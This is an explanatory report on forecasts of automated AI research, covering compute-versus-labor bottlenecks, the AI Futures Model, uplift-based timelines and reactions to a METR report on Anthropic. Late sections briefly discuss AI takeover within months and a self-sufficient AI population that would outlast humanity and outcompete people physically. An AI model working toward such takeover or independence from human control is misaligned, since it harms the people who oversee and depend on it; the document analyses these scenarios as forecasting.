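Y is the pace at which a company finds better methods, L is its research labor (human and AI), K is its experiment compute, and α is the weight on labor. ρ is another way of writing the elasticity σ, and equals (σ − 1)/σ. It is negative when labor and compute are complements and zero in the Cobb-Douglas case.

With α = 0.5, ρ = −1 and K = 1, the formula becomes 1/(0.5/L + 0.5), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. One unit of labor gives a pace of 1, ten units give 1.82, and unlimited labor gives 2. A company could therefore at most double its pace, however many AI researchers it ran. This ceiling rises steeply as ρ approaches zero.

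| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI used this kind of model to argue that a shortage of compute could stop a runaway acceleration. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity between labor and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, quotes this argument and calculates that, with that ρ, AI software could improve at most about six times as fast as it does now. Estimates for other parts of the economy imply ceilings from 2 to 100 times the current speed.

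The ceilings in the table also assume that labor and compute matter equally today. A company that spends well buys whichever helps more per dollar, so its shares of spending give a clue to how much each matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounted for the rest, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.4 would drop from 5.7 to 2.8. If compute's share were only a quarter, the ceiling would be 32. The argument therefore depends on current spending as well as on ρ, and companies publish little about either.

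### Why the direct estimates conflict

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between people and compute at AI companies, rather than borrowing a number from manufacturing. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. People and compute are substitutes if a 10% change in their relative prices leads companies to change their compute per employee by more than 10%, and complements if the change is smaller.

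The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. If that estimate is right, abundant AI labor could make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, because results from small models can mislead and researchers may need experiments close to the size of their company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation got cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if nothing else could replace these experiments. The estimated elasticity became −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding labor would not help without more experiments.

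The data can't show which version is right. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same every year, so the data contain no real variation in the quantity that the second version is about. The one-third figure may also be far off, since Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

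The choice between the two versions matters because, if labor and compute are complements, a fixed supply of chips would prevent a runaway acceleration unless each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers could have started one on their own. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize.

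### Could small experiments be enough?

Sceptics argue that machine learning is an empirical field, where nobody can tell which ideas work without trying them, and trying them takes compute. AI researchers could waste less compute, but only until their experiments were as efficient as possible. After that, since the remaining ideas are harder to find, each improvement would take more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed supply of chips would slow.

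Davidson's best reply is that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips is fixed, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better software doesn't help with those because the frontier moves too. But for ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress on algorithms should have slowed down, but it did not.

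Training compute grew enormously over the same period, which weakens that argument because some of the progress may have depended on the growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others, who found that methods for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, a better method helps only once a company has enough compute to use it, so a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop improving, however good its ideas were. Compute has never stayed flat for long enough to rule this out.

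Davidson also points out that the economic estimates measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI systems doing research might be smarter and think faster than people. In a survey, the median guess of eight human AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. If that is right, a company could reach manufacturing's sixfold ceiling without any superhuman talent, which suggests that the ceiling is too low, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

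The economic data also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a million AI researchers means extrapolating far beyond anything economists have observed. Over longer periods, companies reorganize to make better use of whatever they have plenty of, and fast AI researchers might do this in weeks. They could stop bad experiments early, design better ones, or work on parts of the system that need little testing. Limited compute would prevent a runaway acceleration only if it were a bottleneck for all of these approaches.

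Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He guesses there is a 10% to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In the table, 1,000 times the labor multiplies the pace by about 10 if ρ is −0.2 and by about 32 if ρ is 0. Even a tenfold speedup would be a drastic change, but at ρ = −0.2 it leaves only another threefold gain before the ceiling.

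AI agents need chips as well. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share keeps growing, AI agents will increasingly compete for compute with the experiments they are supposed to improve.

For now, a lack of judgment may limit agents more than a lack of chips. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight research tasks after giving the agents much more powerful chips. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers went from 4.51 to 4.26, so the better chips brought no consistent gain. The agents' weakness was designing experiments. These were small projects, though, and a company training a huge model could easily be limited more by chips than by judgment.

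### From coder to researcher in three stages

The AI Futures Model combines coding, compute and research taste in one forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, research progress depends on how many experiments a company can complete and how much it learns from each. Automated coding lets the company complete more experiments, up to a limit set by compute, while better research taste helps it learn more from each one.

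The first stage of the model ends with the Automated Coder. It starts from the trend in METR's time horizon and adjusts for growth in compute and staff, and for the help AI already gives to research. Each doubling of the horizon can also be easier than the last. The forecasters reason that an AI that eventually beats people at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

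In the second stage, AI does the coding while its research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. The stage goes faster if compute limits the company less, if AI already has good taste at the start, or if its taste improves quickly. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI has the taste of the median researcher at an AI company by the time it makes coding about ten times as fast. But tests of research taste have given mixed results, so this part of the model relies heavily on guesswork.

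More coding labor speeds up research less and less, because the company doesn't have enough compute to run all the experiments it can already write. Most further acceleration has to come from choosing better experiments. The third stage begins when AI has made human researchers unnecessary.

In the model, labor and compute are slight complements, with a median ρ of about −0.15, while Kwa's simpler model for METR uses Cobb-Douglas. Lifland objected that Cobb-Douglas implies infinite progress from infinite compute. Kwa replied that this isn't so absurd, and that the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period anyway. With equal weights, 100 times the labor speeds up research 6.8-fold at a ρ of −0.15 and 10-fold under Cobb-Douglas. This difference is noticeable but small compared with the disagreement over whether near-frontier experiments are essential.

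### Better taste against harder ideas

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed supply of chips. Each time its software doubles in efficiency, its models become more capable and their research taste improves, so they learn more from each experiment. But they have used up some of the easier ideas. Progress keeps accelerating only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The AI Futures Project calls this continued acceleration a taste-only singularity.

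In the project's median case, doubling efficiency makes each experiment about 1.19 times as valuable, but the next doubling takes about 1.24 times as much research effort. Each doubling therefore takes roughly 5% longer than the one before.

If each doubling of efficiency multiplies the value of an experiment by 2^m and the effort needed for the next doubling by 2^β, progress accelerates when m is greater than β. The median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so progress slows. Each doubling of research speed, as opposed to efficiency, takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last, or about 1.2 at these values.

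Small changes in these exponents have large effects. If the first doubling of research speed takes a year and each one takes 1.2 times as long as the last, the fifth takes just over two years. The model behind AI 2027 implied a ratio of about 0.7. At that ratio, the fifth doubling takes about three months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years and four months, though physical limits would end the series.

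Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027. The forecasters based their estimate of how quickly research taste improves on how fast AI has passed through the range of human ability on other measures. Taste may improve differently, since a chess program gets a clear result after every game and a research program may not. In the full model, a company could also move quickly without a taste-only singularity, because it can keep adding compute.

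### Counting efficiency instead of taste

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden start from trends in software efficiency. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden ask how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and call this number r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of effort then more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if r is below 1.

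This is close to the taste condition, with r in place of m/β. In the AI Futures Project's median case, m/β is 0.79. The approaches differ in what feeds back into research. Davidson and Houlden convert everything into a number of parallel workers, then adjust that number upward because the workers also get smarter. The AI Futures Project considers taste the more natural unit, since it expects better choices to drive most of the acceleration. An advantage of using efficiency is that people have measured it for years, while nobody has a long record of AI's research taste.

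*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of r. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. Other researchers estimated 0.83 from computer chess and 1.89 from language models. These estimates fall on both sides of 1, the threshold above which progress keeps accelerating.

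Tadepalli also objects to measuring research in interchangeable workers. The standard formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. If AI can do only some tasks, the ones left to people eventually limit the pace of research. If it can do nearly all of them but doesn't become more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to be spread over more work.

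Both have to improve fast enough. To estimate the first, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. If people still did half the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and another to 8%. This estimate probably overstates how easy automation is, since agents' horizons are far shorter in ordinary work than on tests.

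On these assumptions, the return for task automation is 3.45, well above the required 1, but the return for efficiency is only 1.07. Efficiency is estimated to grow about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about its growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it can't be used to answer the sceptics' main objection.

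### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues propose a way to test the same question with current models. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet that threshold if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

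For a rough comparison, they spread the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives an average of 9% a point. To average 15%, the threshold, the uplift would have had to be more than ninefold. Even fourfold is probably too high, so if the model is right, the feedback was almost certainly below the threshold on average over that period.

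The average could hide a recent rise, because early coding agents helped very little and later ones helped a lot. Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show that the feedback had passed the threshold, because weaker feedback can also speed up progress if the company keeps adding chips and staff.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how feedback could be strong for a while and then fade. AI may be best at improving the parts of training where a computer can check the result quickly. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Once those parts are as efficient as possible, the total cost depends on the parts AI can't improve, and Amdahl's law applies again.

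### What each side should expect to see

The clearest test would be an experiment inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, using AI agents as the labor to keep costs down. Proponents would have good evidence if teams with ten times the agents and the same chips made several times as much progress, while sceptics would have it if those teams just finished more code than they had the chips to run. The cheapest version is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

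The proponents' argument also depends on small experiments reliably predicting the results of large ones. A company could test this by checking whether the methods its AI picks on models a thousandth of full size are still the best in the main training run, and whether the AI's predictions improve with each generation of models. Sceptics would expect many of these methods to fail at full scale, so the company would still have to pay for large trials.

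A taste-only singularity requires new models to get better at choosing experiments faster than new ideas get harder to find. To measure the improvement, a company could have old and new models choose from the same list of proposed experiments, run every experiment on the list, and compare the value of each model's choices. It would also have to record how much research each further gain in efficiency took. In the AI Futures Project's median case, the two rates differ by only about 5% per doubling of efficiency, so a few noisy results would not show which is higher.

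## When do forecasters expect each milestone?

In February 2026, Kwa's research note for METR forecast 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. METR's findings about Anthropic, published between the two forecasts, explain part of the five-year gap. The rest comes from different guesses about how much AI already helps researchers and how quickly that help will grow.

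### From a trend to a date

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster usually picks a quantity that grows as AI improves, estimates how fast it is growing, and guesses how large it will be when the milestone arrives. The AI Futures Project sets a range for each of these numbers and runs many simulations with different values from the ranges. The median forecast is the date by which half of the simulations have reached the milestone.

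The forecasters then adjust the result by judgment. According to the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead's simulations in August 2026 gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder, the AI a company would choose over all its software engineers, by January 2030. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland usually moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

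Since August, the group has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had not allowed for them, so older and newer dates are not strictly comparable.

The group has three methods for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. The original method extends the trend in METR's time horizon until it reaches a length that would let AI replace a company's engineers, though nobody knows what that length is. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he requires, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one year. If horizons double every four months, this change brings the milestone forward by only about six months.

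The shape of the curve matters much more. The forecasters expect each doubling to come sooner than the last. When Kokotajlo instead assumed a steady rate in December 2025, his date moved five years later, to 2034. A steady rate with a shorter doubling time of four months gave 2030 (AI Futures Project published both results). According to Kwa's note for METR, changing the one number that controls the acceleration could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049.

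The second method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this trend and guess how much revenue a company will have when it first builds an Automated Coder. Even a guess ten times too low would make the forecast only about 15 months too early if revenue grows sixfold a year, which is within the range they consider likely. But revenue also depends on how much compute a company sets aside for customers and how much it charges them, neither of which is a good indicator of coding ability.

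### Working out the uplift method

The group prefers a third method, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume the remainder doubles at regular intervals. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives.

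The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Other plausible inputs give quite different dates.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift at the milestone | Months to go | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
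| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 20 | 53 | January 2031 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 | May 2027 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, changes the forecast by only four months. The starting uplift and the doubling time matter more, and people disagree about both. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because of selection bias, so Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, reported an average of 4 in the spring.

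The evidence for the doubling time also comes from Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Part of the jump came from one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the growth was slower.

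Kokotajlo argues that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but that this affects the growth rate only if the bias has been increasing. However, the first survey's figure was the median for people chosen from the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second's was a geometric mean. Some of the growth could come from differences in who was surveyed and how their answers were combined.

A reader who commented on the update raised the more basic objection that a large uplift shows that people work faster with AI, but not that AI could do the job without them. The group's full model assumes that enough progress makes the engineers unnecessary, but the surveys can't test that assumption.

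All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence because the same forecasters chose the key numbers for every method, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried to choose their inputs without looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he chose his inputs for it.

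### How the dates have moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. A forecaster's median can be later than their most likely year. For example, if someone gives a 10% chance that a milestone arrives before 2027, 20% that it arrives in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and smaller chances for each later year, their most likely year is 2027 but their median falls in 2029.

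*Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a member of the team, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggested treating the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed, meaning the team saw about an 80% chance that events would unfold more slowly.

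Progress in summer 2025 fell short of the fastest forecasts. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI could reach a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, but without any very large jumps.

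A new model in December 2025 gave much later dates. With Lifland's median settings, it put the superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old model had put it in January 2027. Corrections to the model caused more of this five-year difference than new evidence did. About two years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The old model had wrongly assumed that software improvements would not get harder to find, and a bug had overstated how much early AI would help. Another year came from including the compute that experiments need, and another from expecting slower growth in compute and staff. Revised estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend, accounted for the remaining year.

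The forecasters' own views changed less than the model did. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model and had expected the superhuman coder in 2030. After the December revision, his median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

By April 2026, those medians had moved earlier, to mid-2030 and mid-2028. Newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast growth in time horizons since 2024. The forecasters now thought horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. They also saw coding agents becoming much more popular. Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

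The August update added the uplift and revenue methods but moved the dates only slightly earlier. The forecasters also began to account for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better methods, so they considered a very fast acceleration less likely. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

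### The November update

The largest change came less than three months later, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. A superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so the forecast implies that the Automated Coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too.

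The earliest of their dates comes from the AI Futures Model. They kept only the simulations in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the figure they derived from METR's report. Half of these simulations reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

These simulations are unusual. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with TASTE, where even the newest models chose between research proposals no better than chance. The predicted dates moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth than in most of these simulations.

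Using simpler methods, the forecasters got dates for the superhuman AI researcher ranging from July 2027 to mid-2028. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, the date is July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. Anthropic has published a graph of how much of its research AI can do at various levels of automation, and extending it gives late 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, is based on the uplift that staff report. The forecasters think this method may be too cautious because it assumes steady exponential growth, though the staff may also be overstating their uplift.

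Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly because they considered it urgent, and they warned that the modeling might contain errors. They haven't determined why their model's predictions differed so much from the data. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, the model may have been more accurate in August than it is now.

### How fast has reality moved compared with AI 2027?

The group also checks its forecasts by comparing real events with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August, with more data, the estimate had risen to 70–90%.

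The result depends heavily on which predictions are included and how they are averaged. The scenario expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. However, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. In February, averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%.

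The comparison is also complicated by an error in the curve the group originally published. METR's 80% time horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's 2025 model. A critic could fairly use the published curve, since that is what readers saw.

The forecasters turn the pace into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, coding is automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 75% of that pace, the same progress takes 28 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. This assumes that real progress will stay at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, even as progress in the scenario speeds up.

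In November, the group announced that reality was ahead of the scenario by one measure. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, when the forecasters approximated AI 2027 with their model, AI first made overall progress 1.7 times as fast in about April 2027. If AI had already reached that speedup by early November 2026, reality was about five months ahead.

But in August, the benefit to researchers was one of the measures that lagged far behind the scenario. AI probably didn't improve enough in three months to explain the whole reversal. Either people had underestimated how much AI was already helping, or METR's new figure is too high. METR's report also doesn't put the other measures in the August comparison, such as test scores, ahead of the scenario. Anyone who says reality is "ahead of AI 2027" therefore needs to say on which measure.

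### Other forecasts since METR's report

On November 6, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though this isn't necessarily what she expects to happen. The extrapolation can give such a short time because each gain in speed shortens the next step. If AI already improves twice as fast as before, and each year's worth of progress at the old pace doubles the speed again, the next year's worth takes six months, the one after takes three, and the total never exceeds twelve months. If each step multiplies the speed by only 1.5, the total comes to 18 months. If the speed stays at twice the old pace, five years' worth of progress takes two and a half years.

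Mowshowitz thinks some people have overreacted to the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that the news shouldn't have surprised people so much, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing rapid internal progress for months.

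According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. This is a warning about when the danger could begin, so it isn't directly comparable to a median date for automated research.

Earlier in the year, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He changed his mind during the autumn and now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, or possibly only a couple of months. His reasons include AI's rapid progress in subjects where a computer can check the answers, and what that progress suggests about AI research.

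Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median for "full automation" is 2040 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Patel's summary doesn't define the term, but Erdil also predicts robots that do household tasks, so it probably covers much more than AI research. The gap between 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 therefore overstates their disagreement.

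Erdil and Kokotajlo are easier to compare on a question they both answered, whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives this about a 20% chance, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. They disagree mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect that feedback to continue through many large improvements. Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate once AI research is fully automated, and thinks the faster progress would soon overcome current weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data.

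Kwa's forecast for METR does not depend on such a singularity. The model has 8 adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and Kwa spent only about 15 hours on it. In a rough version that uses the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026. Getting from 50% to 73% takes about 17 times as much effective compute, so getting from 37.5% to 99% takes about two million times as much. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and AI reaches 99% in the autumn of 2031. The full model gives 2032, partly because it assumes that growth in compute slows after 2029.

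Kwa found that the arrival date of superhuman AI researchers depends most on how much extra capability it takes to automate more tasks and on how quickly software improvements become harder to find. Both would have to be unfavorable to push the date past 2036. Kwa therefore expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless AI progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

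| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa for METR, February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | Median of 2032 | Yes |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Yes |
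| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Yes |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Not stated |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation, probably of most work | Median of 2040 | Not stated |

### How much should METR's report change the dates?

Tadepalli first accepted METR's findings but later doubted that they justified such large revisions. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. By Greenblatt's formula, if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast without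 any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli also thinks the uplift needed to explain the acceleration through AI alone is implausibly large. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models. This assumes that making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people, because larger teams work less efficiently. OpenAI's researchers would typically give up only 40% of their team to keep their models, which by the same reasoning implies an uplift of about 1.3.

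That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI asked its researchers about having the best agents instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. The 1.3 figure measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, so the total benefit of AI must be larger. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably higher than 1.3, but not by much. The point about experiment compute is harder to answer because Anthropic redacted the relevant evidence.

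Even a correct estimate of how much AI helps at Anthropic would not settle when TED-AI will arrive. Tadepalli notes that people who expect TED-AI to take a long time often accept that AI research will be automated soon. They doubt that an automated AI researcher could quickly master other fields, for example because it would still need data from them. METR did not study the step from automating AI research to mastering other fields.

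Davidson draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

### What the track record can show

Nobody has yet built a superhuman AI researcher, so none of these forecasts has been tested against the actual date. Forecasters can check their predictions of test scores, revenue and compute along the way, but accurate predictions of these don't guarantee an accurate date for the milestone, because that date also depends on how capable AI must be to replace people. Kwa also couldn't test the METR model on earlier years, because AI automated very little of its own development before 2025.

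The revisions are a reason not to rely on any one date. In December 2025, and again in August 2026, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had put the superhuman coder in 2030, later than his old model did. By November he was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher for 2027. Within months his caution had come to seem excessive, though neither milestone had yet been reached to show whether it was.

Older forecasts have the same problem. The AI Futures Project thinks people who made forecasts by comparing computers with the brain have a surprisingly good record. It cites the AI researcher Shane Legg, who has said since 2001 that there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. But the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom it also cites, predicted in 1988 that such AI would arrive by 2010 and later changed the date to 2040.

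Experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded, so asking more experts doesn't resolve the uncertainty. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation.

The AI Futures Project suggests a rule of thumb: expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The faster pace that METR found at Anthropic began around October 2025, so by this rule it would continue until late 2027.

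## What does a milestone about AI research leave out?

If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026, the company that built it would no longer need human AI researchers. But people would still make its chips, run its power plants, test new drugs on patients and decide which model to train next.

How much these gaps matter depends on what the milestone is for. Some people want an early warning that AI may soon become far more capable, while others want to know when AI will transform the economy. A milestone can be good for one purpose and nearly useless for the other.

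### Chips, factories and power

Cotra applies the thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy separately to AI research and to AI production. Production covers chips, chip factories, their equipment suppliers, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. On Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that AI research would reach adequacy, where AI could make some progress without people, within a couple of years. Parity, where losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, might take another couple of years. The equivalent of millions of researchers would then be at work instead of thousands, so she expected supremacy within one more year.

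Cotra expects production to follow, because AI at that stage would learn new skills from far less data than current models need, including the skills for mining, electrical engineering and making semiconductors. Reaching the production thresholds would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. At production supremacy, involving people would do more harm than good in almost any physical contest that an observer unfamiliar with humans could judge, such as mining ore or launching something into space.

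Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, which would keep growing if every person died, comes near the start of this range. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that the systems might at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. That is AI research, which a superhuman AI researcher should be very good at. But such improvements would eventually run out, and the systems would then have to build more hardware while maintaining everything they already had.

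AI would need more than ability to be self-sufficient. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them all, and those people died, the power might fail before the AI had built the robots it needed. In January 2026, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In her forecasts on the same site, she gave it a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026, compared with 10% for nearly full automation of AI research.

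### Robots, repairs and know-how

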